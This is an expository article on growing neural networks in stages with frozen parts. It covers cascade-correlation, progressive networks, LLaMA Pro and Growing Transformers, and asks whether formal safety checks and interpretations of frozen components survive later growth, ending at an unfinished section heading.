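# Growing neural networks in stages, checking each stage, and whether the frozen parts stay interpretable

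## What does it mean to grow a network in stages and check each one?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure adjusts until the program performs well on examples. Developers usually choose the network's size and layout in advance and then adjust all the weights together. In staged growth, they start with a small network, add a piece, train it, freeze its weights so that later training cannot change them, and repeat. In an early example, *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, Fahlman and Lebiere (1989) added units one at a time and froze each unit's incoming weights, after which the unit served as a "permanent feature-detector" for whatever came later.

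The appeal for safety is that people might understand and check each small addition once, and keep those results as the network grows around it. *Neural net / decision tree hybrids*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expresses a similar hope for networks built from modules, provided that both the modules and the signals between them stay simple enough for people to understand and verify.

### Units, weights and training

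A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the preceding layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the unit's activation on that input. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

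*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a paper on proving facts about networks, gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network has one input x, two hidden units A and B, and one output. Unit A computes ReLU(x), unit B computes ReLU(−x), and the output is A minus B, which always equals x. With x = 3, A is 3, B is 0 and the output is 3. With x = −2, A is 0, B is 2 and the output is −2.

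A training program repeatedly runs the network on a finite set of examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts every trainable weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Freezing a weight excludes it from these adjustments. Developers hope that the network will also behave correctly on inputs outside the examples, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that.

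### The growth loop

A component is any piece a developer adds to a network: a unit, a layer, a block of layers, a whole sub-network, or an adapter (a small trainable part attached to a large frozen model). One growth stage runs as follows.

1. Add a component. Developers often do this without changing the network's outputs at the moment of insertion, for instance by giving a new unit outgoing weights of zero.
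2. Train the component while the earlier ones stay frozen.
3. Check the whole network against a stated requirement. Checking the component alone would miss any harm that comes from its effect on the rest.
4. If the network passes, freeze the component and begin the next stage. If it fails, throw the component away, go back to the last version that passed, and try something else.

Recent work contains most of the pieces of this loop, though not usually together. In *CAGE-NAS*, Florido Gomez and Rivaud (2026) test whether training can still make progress with a network's current layout. They keep the layout if it passes; otherwise, they insert a neuron that leaves the outputs unchanged and test again. The test compares the direction in which the outputs should move to reduce the error with the nearest direction the current weights can produce. To pass, the gap between the two must be less than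 half the size of the achievable direction. A passed test, which they call a certificate, proves that a suitably small training step will lower the error on the training examples. It does not measure safety, so a network could pass at every stage and still produce a dangerous output. Their experiments used very small networks, with fewer than 600 weights and biases, on a synthetic task.

*SoftModel* (Xie, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, has a clearer accept-or-reject step. All training and growth happen in a working copy, which replaces the version in service only if it scores strictly better on recent labelled data kept out of training. But Xie rejects freezing, so every weight stays trainable throughout the model's life, and the accept-or-reject step is meant to keep the model stable. *Growing Transformers* (2025), which stacks new layers on frozen ones in a transformer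 (the design behind current language models), reports that the early layers cannot be revised directly once they are frozen, and that long growth schedules can leave the model increasingly rigid.

The loop draws on three strands of research that developed separately. Work on growing networks mostly aimed at faster learning and compact networks. Research on formal verification, the attempt to prove facts about a program, dealt with finished networks. As late as 2024, Pham and Sun wrote in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* that, to the best of their knowledge, retraining a network without losing its proven properties was an unexplored topic. Interpretability is the effort to explain what networks compute internally. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the field's modern form to researchers who inspected the units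 of trained image and text networks by hand.

### A safety requirement, and how to establish it

A safety requirement states that for every input in a given set, the network's output meets a given condition. This is precise enough for a program to check, unlike "the network should be safe." Pham and Sun write the requirement as a precondition on the input that implies a postcondition on the output.

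The standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers built a prototype that replaces a two-gigabyte lookup table with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the possible pieces of advice: weak left, strong left, weak right, strong right, and "clear of conflict" (no turn needed). The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

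One of the requirements in *Reluplex* concerns an intruder straight ahead and coming closer. The precondition covers every input in which

- the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away,
- it lies within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead,
- its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, so that it flies in almost exactly the opposite direction, and
- the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960.

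For all such inputs, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. At those speeds the two aircraft are less than a second apart horizontally, so the requirement covers only a small part of the range of situations the system could face. It also applies only to the advice. Katz and colleagues leave to future work whether following that advice would prevent a collision.

Earlier certification work on the system ran 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider this insufficient because distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, so a faulty region can lie between the sampled points. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) makes the same objection to testing in general. A proof that the requirement holds has to cover every point in the range, and a program that looks for such a proof is called a verifier. The verifier *Reluplex*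 searches for an input that breaks the requirement, and if the search finishes without finding one, no such input exists. For the head-on requirement, it found none in any of the 42 networks to which the requirement applies, after nearly eight hours of computing in total.

Checks on other requirements had less clear results. One requirement was that after a "weak left", with plenty of vertical separation, the network should either repeat that advice or give "clear of conflict". The verifier found an input that violated this, confirming a fault also seen in simulations. The planned fix was retraining, but Pham and Sun expect retraining to break properties that a network had already satisfied, so those would need to be checked again. On another requirement the verifier ran out of time, which a growth loop meant to provide a guarantee would have to treat as a failure. Reviewers judged a further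 requirement too strict after 35 networks violated it, because they found the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice acceptable. A failed check can therefore mean that the requirement is wrong, and someone has to decide whether the fault is in the requirement or the network.

All of this concerns controllers with a few hundred units and five inputs. For a language model, even writing down the set of inputs and the condition on the output is hard, and developers mostly check such models by testing them on samples.

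### What it means to interpret a component

A proof that the network meets the head-on requirement does not explain how the network computes its scores. Barez and colleagues distinguish studying a network's behaviour, meaning its pairs of inputs and outputs, from studying its mechanism, meaning the activations and weights that produce those outputs. Interpreting a component means explaining its mechanism in terms a person can follow.

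The simplest case is a unit that responds to one thing. In the survey's example, a unit is strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and raising or lowering its activation by hand shifts the model's output towards or away from blue-related matters. The intervention matters because a unit can be active on "blue" without the rest of the network using it. A feature is a property of the input, such as blueness, that a unit or a direction in a layer's activations (a particular weighted combination of units) responds to. Barez and colleagues use the word for the direction itself and also require it to have a causal effect on behaviour.

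Many units respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that might fire for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. The leading account of such units is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. For example, two units can hold three features if the features are represented by arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When one feature is fully active, a reading along either of the other arrows gives −½, which a later ReLU turns into zero. When two features are fully active at once, each reads as ½ instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well as long as features are rare and seldom active together. Because the features share units, a single unit can respond to several unrelated ones.

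Elhage and colleagues developed this account in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) using small artificial networks, where the same layer could contain both cleanly readable units and mixed ones. Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis for large language models; mixed units can also arise when a network has enough units to give each feature its own. They add that explanations are often incomplete even when they are right. For example, an experiment may show that one block retrieves facts about Paris without ruling out that other blocks do too.

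### Four things that growth might preserve

"Keeping the results" of a check or an explanation could mean that a component's weights stay the same, that its activations on a given input stay the same, that the whole network's behaviour stays the same, or that what people said about the component is still true. Some of these can hold while others fail, even in the two-unit network above, whose output equals its input. Suppose that A and B are frozen, and that the network's safety requirement is that the output lies between 0 and 1 for every x between 0 and 1.

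One way to grow the network is to add a new unit C beside A and B. C computes ReLU(x − 1), and training raises its outgoing weight from 0 to 2. Another way is to insert a component in front of A and B that doubles the input after training.

| Network | A's weights | A's activation at x = 3 | Output at x = 3 | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 3 | 3 | holds |
| C added, outgoing weight 0 | same | 3 | 3 | holds |
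| C added, outgoing weight 2 | same | 3 | 7 | holds |
| Doubling component in front | same | 6 | 6 | fails |

Freezing kept A's weights the same in every row, but by itself it guaranteed nothing else. When C was added beside A, A's activations stayed the same because nothing upstream of A had changed, but the network's output at x = 3 more than doubled. The requirement still held because C outputs 0 for every input up to 1. When the doubling component was added in front of A, A received different inputs and the requirement failed. For example, an input of 0.8 now gives 1.6. Testing only 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 would have missed this failure.

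Whether an explanation stays true as the network grows depends on what it describes. Two descriptions of A are true at the start: "A equals the input whenever the input is positive", and "for positive inputs, A's activation is the network's answer". The first describes what A responds to, and the second describes what A does for the output. Adding C makes only the second false, while adding the doubling component makes only the first false. Someone who had written only "A handles positive inputs" might not notice either change.

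A network's internals can also change while its behaviour stays the same. If a developer unfreezes A, doubles its incoming weight and halves its outgoing one, the network gives exactly the same outputs as before, but every positive activation of A is twice as large. Barez and colleagues warn that when developers keep updating a model after release, the mechanism behind a behaviour may change without affecting measured performance. Rerunning every check after each change would catch broken requirements, but not an explanation that had become false. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Provably Safe Model Updates* that cost, delay or missing data often make rerunning every check impractical.

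## How are parts added while earlier parts stay fixed?

Fahlman and Lebiere's cascade-correlation method adds one hidden unit at a time, so it is the easiest example of growing a network on frozen parts. Later methods add whole layers, sub-networks or transformer blocks. They differ mainly in which inputs a new part receives and how much of the old network stays frozen.

### One unit at a time

Cascade-correlation was designed to speed up training. When training adjusts all the weights at once, each hidden unit has to adapt to inputs and errors that keep shifting because the other units are changing too. Fahlman and Lebiere called this the moving target problem. They avoided it by training one hidden unit at a time while keeping the rest of the network fixed.

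The network starts with no hidden units. Every input, including a constant input of 1 that supplies the bias, connects directly to every output.

1. Train all the weights that lead into the outputs until the error stops falling. The operator decides in advance how many passes through the training examples to allow without a significant improvement.
2. Measure the error on the whole training set. If it is low enough, stop.
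3. Otherwise, create a pool of candidate units with different random weights. Each candidate receives every input and the activation of every hidden unit already in the network. Its own activation leads nowhere yet, so the candidates affect neither the network nor one another.
4. Train each candidate's incoming weights to raise a score, S, for how closely its activation follows the remaining error.
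5. When the scores stop rising, install the best candidate, freeze its incoming weights and go back to step 1.

The score is

S = Σₒ | Σₚ (Vₚ − V̄) · (Eₚₒ − Ēₒ) |

where p runs over the training examples and o over the network's outputs. Vₚ is the candidate's activation on example p, Eₚₒ is the error that remains at output o on that example, and a bar marks the average over all examples. The inner sum is far from zero when the activation rises and falls together with the error, or exactly against it.

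In the smallest parity problem, for example, the output should be +1 when exactly one of two inputs is on and −1 otherwise. A network with no hidden units, whose output adds up its weighted inputs, can do no better than output 0 every time. The error (output minus target) is then +1 when the inputs agree and −1 when they differ. A candidate that copies the first input scores 0, since its activation is uncorrelated with the error. A candidate that is active only when both inputs are on scores 1, and one that is active when exactly one input is on scores 2. After the highest-scoring candidate is added, step 1 gives it an outgoing weight of 2 and sets the bias to −1, which makes all four outputs correct.

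To raise S, the program changes each incoming weight wᵢ in proportion to

∂S/∂wᵢ = Σₚ,ₒ σₒ (Eₚₒ − Ēₒ) f′ₚ Iᵢₚ

where Iᵢₚ is what the candidate receives along that connection, f′ₚ is the slope of its non-linear function on example p, and σₒ is +1 or −1 to match the sign of the inner sum. Backpropagation, the standard training procedure, has to pass error signals back through every hidden layer. Cascade-correlation only ever trains one layer of weights, so it can do without this. It can also store the activations of frozen units on every training example and reuse them, because everything those units receive comes from the inputs or from other frozen units.

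Because the score uses an absolute value, a candidate can correlate either positively or negatively with the error, since its outgoing weight can take either sign. Fahlman and Lebiere point out that in a network with several outputs, a unit can sometimes reduce the error at two of them by pushing them in opposite directions. A single frozen unit may therefore have more than one function from the start, which would make it harder to describe in one phrase.

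The main test was the two-spirals problem, in which the network has to learn which of two interlocking spirals each of 194 points lies on. With a pool of eight candidates, all 100 runs succeeded. They took an average of 1,700 passes through the examples and built between 12 and 19 hidden units. The best earlier result had taken 8,000 passes, and standard backpropagation 20,000, on a network with 15 hidden units. An average run took about 19 million multiply-and-add steps, compared with 438 million for the best earlier result and 1.1 billion for standard backpropagation.

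On parity problems with eight inputs, the method needed four or five hidden units and an average of 357 passes through the training data across five trials, where other researchers had reported about 2,000 for backpropagation. In a few trials with ten inputs, networks trained on half of the 1,024 possible patterns got 96% of the others right, and networks trained on a quarter got 90%. These problems are tiny, and the comparisons are with other researchers' runs on networks with different layouts. The results show that a network can learn hard patterns with every hidden unit frozen, but they don't isolate what the freezing contributed.

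Fahlman and Lebiere, who developed cascade-correlation, mention a 1986 model by Gallant that also froze its units after installing them. In *GradMax*, Evci, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2022) call cascade-correlation the first algorithm, to their knowledge, that grows a network during training. *Scalable Real-Time Recurrent Learning Using Columnar-Constructive Networks* (2023) applies the idea of adding and then freezing units to recurrent units, whose past activations feed back into them. Each stage trains several units that do not depend on one another, freezes their incoming and recurrent weights, and passes their activations to the units of the next stage.

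### Whole layers and whole sub-networks

In *Forward Thinking*, Hettinger, Christensen and colleagues (2017) built a network one hidden layer at a time. They trained a network with one hidden layer, froze that layer, and threw away the output layer. Then they ran every training example through the frozen layer and used the resulting activations, with the original labels, to train the next hidden layer and a new output layer. They repeated this until adding another layer no longer helped. Each layer thus learns features that suit an output layer placed directly on top of it, which may not be the features a deeper network would need at that depth.

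Hettinger and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A network of ordinary layers trained one layer at a time was almost as accurate on the test set as an identical network trained by backpropagation, and it trained about 30% faster. It fitted the training examples more closely but did no better on new ones, which is a sign of overfitting, although Hettinger and colleagues list resistance to overfitting among the advantages of freezing.

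A second network, built from convolutional layers (which apply the same small filters across an image), did better than an identical network trained conventionally. It reached 99.72% accuracy and took 24 seconds per pass instead of 53. But MNIST is an easy test, and Hettinger and colleagues cite two earlier papers in which layer-by-layer training performed poorly.

Both of these methods keep one set of outputs for one task. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, wanted a network to learn a sequence of tasks without losing the earlier ones. For each new task they add a complete sub-network, which they call a column, with its own outputs. They freeze all the earlier columns and let the new one read from them through side connections. Layer i of column k computes

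hᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = f( Wᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ hᵢ₋₁⁽ᵏ⁾ + Σ_{j<k} Uᵢ⁽ᵏ:ʲ⁾ hᵢ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾ )

where h is a layer's list of activations and f is the ReLU. The first term is an ordinary layer, in which the weights W act on the layer below in the same column. The second adds what the layers below in all the earlier columns supply, through the side weights U. Training adjusts only the W and U of the new column. Since no connection leads from a new column back into an old one, an old column computes exactly what it did before.

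The experiments used Pong variants, other Atari games and 3D mazes. Rusu and colleagues measured each network's score over the whole of its training as a percentage of the score of a network trained on the new game alone. The median for two-column networks was 169% on the Pong variants, 112% on the other Atari games and 115% on the mazes. Retraining all of a network that had learned an earlier game gave 160%, 110% and 112%, but destroyed the earlier skill. So freezing did not lower scores in these tests, though the two-column network was also larger, and each result averages the best three of 25 runs. Columns frozen with random weights gave 131%, 95% and 108%, so most of the benefit came from what the old columns had learned.

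The network gets large because each new column needs side connections from every earlier one. With k columns there are k(k − 1)/2 sets of these connections, so four columns need 6 sets and twelve need 66. The number of weights therefore grows with the square of the number of tasks, while the number of hidden units grows only in proportion to it. The task also has to be specified, because nothing in the network chooses between the columns.

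*LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (Kushawaha, Swikir and Abu-Dakka, 2026) keeps the frozen columns but changes the side connections. Between layers of 400 units, a full set of side weights has 400 × 400 = 160,000 entries. The paper replaces it with the product of two thin matrices, 400 × r and r × 400, which together have only 6,400 weights if, for example, r = 8. The number r is called the rank, and the technique comes from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to build adapters for language models. The number of connections still grows with the square of the number of tasks, but each connection has far fewer weights. Each connection also has a trainable gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that can shut out an unhelpful column.

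On a sequence of twelve simulated robot tasks, with three runs each, this design succeeded in 97.8% of trials on average. Separate networks trained from scratch averaged 90.3%, and the original design with full side connections averaged 77.4%. The original design fell behind the separate networks because of two tasks, assembling parts and placing an object on a shelf, where it scored zero and the separate networks scored 86.0% and 90.5%. On the other ten tasks it averaged 92.9%, slightly above the separate networks' 90.7%. Kushawaha and colleagues attribute failures like those two to irrelevant signals from old columns, which a new column cannot switch off. Because they changed the gates and the rank together, the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

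Their system is close to the growth loop described earlier, but uses tests instead of proofs. A column can be frozen once its success rate stays above a set threshold. In use, a separate language model that receives no further training splits an instruction into steps and picks a column for each, so a person doesn't have to name the task. If no column succeeds, the system trains a new one. In one trial, the researchers withheld the column for opening drawers. The language model tried the columns for opening doors and for reaching. Both failed, so the system trained a drawer column.

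### Adding a part without disturbing the output

A new column can safely start with random weights because it has its own outputs. When a new part feeds into outputs already in use, random weights disturb them immediately. Hettinger and colleagues saw accuracy dip each time they added a layer. Function-preserving insertion avoids this by starting the new part with weights that leave every output unchanged.

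The simplest way is to give the new unit an outgoing weight of 0, as with unit C in the previous section's two-unit network. A unit contributes its activation times its outgoing weight, so it contributes nothing if either is zero. If both are zero, though, the unit can't be trained, because a training step changes the outgoing weight in proportion to the activation and the incoming weights in proportion to the outgoing weight. If only the outgoing weight is zero, the first step moves it away from zero, and the incoming weights can then change too.

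Evci and colleagues usually set a new unit's incoming weights to zero instead of its outgoing weights. The unit's activation is then 0 on every input, provided that its non-linear function maps 0 to 0, so they can choose outgoing weights that make the first changes to the incoming weights as large as possible. Which method is better seems to depend on the network. In one image-recognition test, networks grown with zero outgoing weights reached 92.4% accuracy, and those grown with zero incoming weights reached 91.1%. In another network design, the two methods were practically equal.

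Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, preserve the network's function without zeroing the new parts. To widen a layer, they copy a unit and divide its outgoing weights between the copies. In the two-unit network, A would become two identical units with an outgoing weight of ½ each. They usually add a little noise so that the copies can become different during training, which means the new network's outputs match the old ones only approximately. To deepen a network, they insert a layer that passes its inputs through unchanged. This works with ReLU units because applying ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once, but it fails for some other non-linear functions. Splitting a unit changes an existing outgoing weight, so the earlier parts are not strictly frozen even at the moment of insertion.

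Chen and colleagues say that cascade-correlation froze old units to protect them from bad adjustments while a new, randomly connected unit adapted. They argue that if the new part does no harm at the start, this danger disappears and all the weights can keep training. Their widened networks reached the accuracy of a full-size network trained from scratch sooner than that network did.

Many growth methods since then, including recent ones, also retrain the old weights, so their results are weak evidence about networks with frozen parts. Evci and colleagues use such a method, as do Chatzis, Kordonis and colleagues (2026) in *Shared-Weights Extender and Gradient Voting for Neural Network Expansion*, who found that new units often die. They trained small networks on MNIST, doubled the hidden layer and trained for five more passes. With ordinary random starting weights, between 82% and 93% of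 the new units then gave 0 on every example. Such a unit can't recover, because the slope of the ReLU is zero there and no error signal gets through. Their remedy shifts a small part of the old units' incoming weights to the new unit, which left no dead units in these tests, but a developer who has frozen the old units can't use it because it changes their weights.

Wu, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *LLaMA Pro*, combine function-preserving insertion with frozen parts in a large language model. A transformer block adds its results to what it receives. For an input x it computes

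x′ = x + attention(x), then y = x′ + feedforward(x′)

leaving out a rescaling step before each part. Each of the two parts ends in a multiplication by a matrix. If both of those matrices contain only zeros, the parts add nothing and y = x. The researchers copied existing blocks and zeroed these two matrices in each copy. An earlier proposal had zeroed the rescaling step, but in this kind of model it leaves the feed-forward part with two zero factors multiplied together, which blocks learning just as it does for a single unit.

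"LLaMA Pro: Progressive LLaMA with Block Expansion" starts with LLaMA2-7B, a model with 32 blocks, inserts one new block after every four, and trains only the eight new blocks on 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics. The expanded model solved 28.7% of the problems on one programming test, up from 13.1%, while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, went from 46.9% to 47.9%. CodeLLaMA, which Meta made by retraining all the weights of the same base model on far more code, solved 33.5% of the programming problems but fell to 31.1% on MMLU.

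In a further experiment on legal texts, they varied where the new blocks went.

| Method | General language tasks, average | Legal task |
|---|---|---|
| Eight new blocks, spread through the model | 56.7 | 75.1 |
| Eight new blocks on top | 56.2 | 61.0 |
| Eight new blocks at the bottom | 29.4 | 0.8 |
| No new blocks, all weights retrained | 55.0 | 70.6 |
| LoRA adapters on frozen weights | 58.2 | 65.3 |

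All three sets of new blocks left the outputs unchanged at first, but training ruined the model with the new blocks at the bottom. The frozen blocks above them received very different inputs, as unit A did when the doubling component was placed in front of it. Function-preserving insertion therefore keeps the outputs unchanged only at the moment of insertion. Blocks added on top don't change any earlier activations, which is what a developer would want for keeping old checks and explanations, but they learned the new subject much less well than blocks spread through the model.

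A language model may not need an exactly neutral start. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) starts each new block from the average of two neighbouring blocks, which changes the outputs, and reports better results than with neutral copies. It also adds new blocks only in the lower half of the model and deletes the model's last few blocks, so the final model doesn't contain the original intact.

### A language model grown on frozen blocks

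*LLaMA Pro* started with a finished model, whereas in *Growing Transformers*, Andrey Bochkov grew small language models almost from scratch. From the start, he fixed the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, deriving its entries from the shapes of the characters. He trained three blocks, froze them, stacked three more on top and trained those, then added another three the same way. The error jumped whenever he added a group, because the new blocks started with random weights, but it fell back quickly.

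For comparison, he trained a nine-block model with the same fixed table all at once, on the same 4 billion tokens. The grown model never had more than 105.0 million trainable weights at a time, compared with 180.5 million for the model trained all at once. This saves memory because a training program stores extra numbers for each weight it adjusts. But the grown model's final training perplexity was about 11% worse, at 4.12 compared with 3.71. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A value of 4 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

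Of those 105.0 million trainable weights, about 67 million belong to the output layer, which turns the last block's activations into predictions. Bochkov retrained this layer at every stage. Like cascade-correlation, this method freezes only inner parts of the network.

After 50,000 training steps, the grown model was far ahead of the conventional one, with a perplexity of 10.63 against 28.62. It still led at step 550,000, but the conventional model had overtaken it by step 600,000. The grown model's last three blocks seem to have been added around step 650,000, where the training record shows a jump. With them, its perplexity fell only from 4.21 to 4.12 by the end of training, while the conventional model's fell from 4.04 to 3.71.

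Each figure comes from a single run, and Bochkov did not tune the settings for each model separately. But the grown model also did worse when he repeated the comparison with two other kinds of token table, scoring 4.04 against 3.77 and 4.16 against 3.72. Because the gap appears in all three pairs of runs, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

He then grew a larger model four blocks at a time, up to 16 blocks and 269.7 million weights, training it on 68.9 billion tokens. This time each token entered the model only as its number written in 16 binary digits. Long growth schedules can cause rigidity, so he added LoRA phases after the stages that reached 8, 12 and 16 blocks. These phases trained low-rank changes to the weights of all the blocks while keeping the original weights frozen.

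These phases break strict freezing. After the last one, Bochkov merged the changes into the blocks, so the final model's early blocks no longer have the weights they had when he first froze them. The changes were also sizable. He chose very high ranks to use the same budget of about 117.5 million trainable weights. In the first LoRA phase, the adapters contained more weights than the eight blocks they modified, which have about 101 million.

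The final model scored 28.92% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam on which guessing would yield about 25%. Before the last LoRA phase, it scored 24.58%. Bochkov also raised the share of instruction-and-answer examples in the training data at that point, from 5% to 33%, so either change, or both, could explain the improvement. He presents the run as evidence that such growth is workable and doesn't claim to know which change helped.

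### The price of freezing

Later training cannot correct the mistakes in a frozen part, and how much this matters depends on what information the later parts receive. Suppose the first stage of growth had produced only unit A from the two-unit network. Unit A outputs 0 for every negative input, so a layer stacked on top of it receives 0 for both −1 and −2 and cannot distinguish them, however long it trains. A cascade-correlation unit also receives x itself, so the next stage could build unit B to provide the information that A loses.

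Each layer in Hettinger and colleagues' network receives only the previous layer's output, whereas each column in a progressive network receives the original input. Transformer blocks fall between these because each block adds to what it receives without replacing it. Information can pass a bad block, but later blocks have to compensate for whatever that block added.

Even a successful repair leaves the faulty part in place. The network then contains a mistake and a correction that cancels it, and anyone who studies only one of them will get a misleading picture of what the network does. The mistake and its correction also use up units that could have done something else.

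Useful old parts can also limit how well a new part learns. Rusu and colleagues found that the worst results on new Atari games came from columns that relied entirely on old visual features and learned none of their own. One explanation they suggest is that the old features allowed quick progress towards a mediocre solution, where training then got stuck.

It is hard to say how much freezing reduces performance overall. The gap Bochkov found is the most direct evidence, but his study has no model that grew in the same steps with its old blocks left trainable, so part of the gap may come from growth itself. That is plausible because Evci and colleagues froze nothing, yet their best grown network reached 68.6% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, against 70.8% for a network that started at full size.

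In the legal-text experiment, by contrast, the model with frozen old blocks and eight new ones beat the model whose weights were all retrained. This is most likely because the frozen part was already a capable language model and the new blocks added capacity, whereas Bochkov froze blocks that had only just begun to learn. Freezing should hurt performance least when the frozen part is already good at something the new task needs.

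Freezing weights without growing the network can work much worse. Kushawaha and colleagues also tested PackNet, which keeps the network at a fixed size and reserves some of its weights for each task. It averaged 23.2% over the twelve tasks and scored zero on each of the last seven, as expected if it had run out of free weights.

Developers can limit the drawbacks of freezing by being careful about what they freeze. The pool of candidates in cascade-correlation makes it less likely that a useless unit becomes permanent. Gates let a later part ignore an earlier one. The more thorough remedy is to change the old weights after all, as Bochkov did with LoRA. Wu and colleagues also did this when they turned *LLaMA Pro* into an assistant that follows instructions. They retrained every block, including the 32 they had kept frozen until then, so any earlier check or explanation of those blocks would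 describe weights that the assistant no longer has.

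## What does freezing guarantee, and what can still change?

A frozen component keeps its weights, but the signals it receives may change as the network grows, as unit A's did behind the doubling component. A short proof shows that, under a stricter condition, the component keeps computing exactly the same function of the network's input, however much the network grows elsewhere. But many growth methods break this condition, and even when it holds, the network as a whole can still change.

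### When a frozen part keeps its function

The condition applies to a group of units. These units may feed one another, but every other signal into the group must come directly from the network's input. Growth must not add connections into the group, and everything that enters its calculations must stay fixed. The hidden units of a cascade-correlation network form such a group, as do the old columns of a progressive network.

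Each unit j in the group computes

aⱼ(x) = f( Σᵢ wⱼᵢ aᵢ(x) + bⱼ )

where x is the network's input and the sum runs over everything that feeds unit j. In a network without loops, the units have an order in which each one receives signals only from x and from units earlier in the order. The first unit receives only x. Its weights and bias are fixed, so its activation on x is the same as before the network grew. The second unit receives x and perhaps the first unit's activation, neither of which has changed, so its activation is the same too. The argument continues to the last unit. It works for any x, so every unit in the group computes the same function as before. For recurrent units, it works one time step at a time, provided that they start from the same state.

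Rusu and colleagues make this argument for progressive networks. It holds only if the side connections run one way and the old weights are frozen. Pham and Sun also use one-way connections for new units, but they only discourage changes to the old weights, because old features may become outdated and need light tuning. The old units can therefore drift, so Pham and Sun have to recheck earlier proofs after training.

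### What breaks the condition

A new connection into an old unit can change what the unit computes, even though every stored weight stays the same. Suppose unit A computes ReLU(x). If it gains a connection of weight 1 from a new unit that outputs 5, it computes ReLU(x + 5) instead.

A block inserted below a frozen one has a similar effect. In *LLaMA Pro*, only the first four of the 32 old blocks come before all the new ones, so the other 28 receive different inputs as soon as the new blocks start to contribute. After training, seven of the model's nine reported benchmark scores were higher than the base model's and two were slightly lower. One of the two was HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, which fell from 78.59 to 77.94. This is a good outcome for general ability, but an average can stay steady even when some answers go from right to wrong.

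Adapters on earlier layers change what those layers compute without changing the stored weights. A layer with a frozen weight matrix W and a LoRA adapter computes with W + AB, where A and B are the adapter's two thin matrices. In the LoRA phases of *Growing Transformers*, every existing block had adapters on six matrices, four in its attention part and two in its feed-forward part, so no block was guaranteed to keep its original function. Removing an adapter restores the layer's original function exactly, unless the developer has merged the adapter into the weights and discarded the originals.

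Normalisation is easier to overlook. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales a unit's value z to

γ (z − μ)/σ + β

where γ and β are trained weights. The mean μ and standard deviation σ are not weights but statistics of the data. During training the layer takes them from the current batch of examples. In use it relies on moving averages collected during training, as *Overcoming Recency Bias of Normalization Statistics in Continual Learning* (2023) explains. A developer who freezes only the weights may leave those averages running. With γ = 1 and β = 0, for example, a value of 3 becomes 1 when the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. If new data move the mean to 5, the same value becomes −1, and a ReLU then turns it into 0.

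*Continual Learning via Local Module Composition* (2021) warns that changes in a network's statistics can make it forget old tasks even when none of its parameters has changed. For networks built from modules, the paper proposes freezing a module's statistics along with its weights.

How far the statistics drift depends on the data. *Continual Normalization* (2022) tracked the running means and variances in a small two-layer network as it learned five versions of the MNIST digits in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Only the second layer's mean stayed stable. Errors in the first layer's statistics changed its features and affected the final prediction. But the network's weights were also training, so the experiment doesn't show how drifting statistics would affect a frozen network. *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning* (2022) found that first-layer statistics stayed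 stable on a sequence of photograph-recognition tasks. It also found more forgetting with batch normalisation when the inputs change a lot between tasks, as shuffled digits do.

Many current language models use another method, RMSNorm, which keeps no running averages. It divides each unit's activation by the root mean square of the whole layer:

zᵢ = gᵢ xᵢ / √( (x₁² + … + xₕ²)/h )

Here h is the number of units in the layer and gᵢ is a trained factor called the gain. Because all the units share the divisor, a new unit can change an old unit's normalised value even if the two are not connected.

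Adding units to a layer with root-mean-square normalisation can change the old units' normalised values, even when the new units output 0. Suppose a layer has two units, each with a gain of 1 and an activation of 1 on some input. The root mean square is 1, so both normalised values are 1. Adding three units that output 0 lowers the root mean square to √(2/5), about 0.63, and raises the old units' normalised values to about 1.58. *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* (Gesmundo and Maile, 2023) corrects for this by multiplying the old gains by √(old width/new width). Here that factor is also √(2/5), so the values return to exactly 1. The correction changes some old weights, and it is exact only while the new units output 0. If training gives them activations of 2, 1 and 1, the old units' normalised values fall to 0.5.

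Gesmundo and Maile point out that some earlier methods for widening transformers preserved the function only approximately because of normalisation. *SPARKLING* (2026), a method for widening models during training, aims to preserve the root mean square of a layer's activations. This keeps their overall scale steady but doesn't fix the values of individual units. In the proof above, a shared normalisation step has to count as a connection from every unit in the layer to every other.

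### How the network can change around a frozen part

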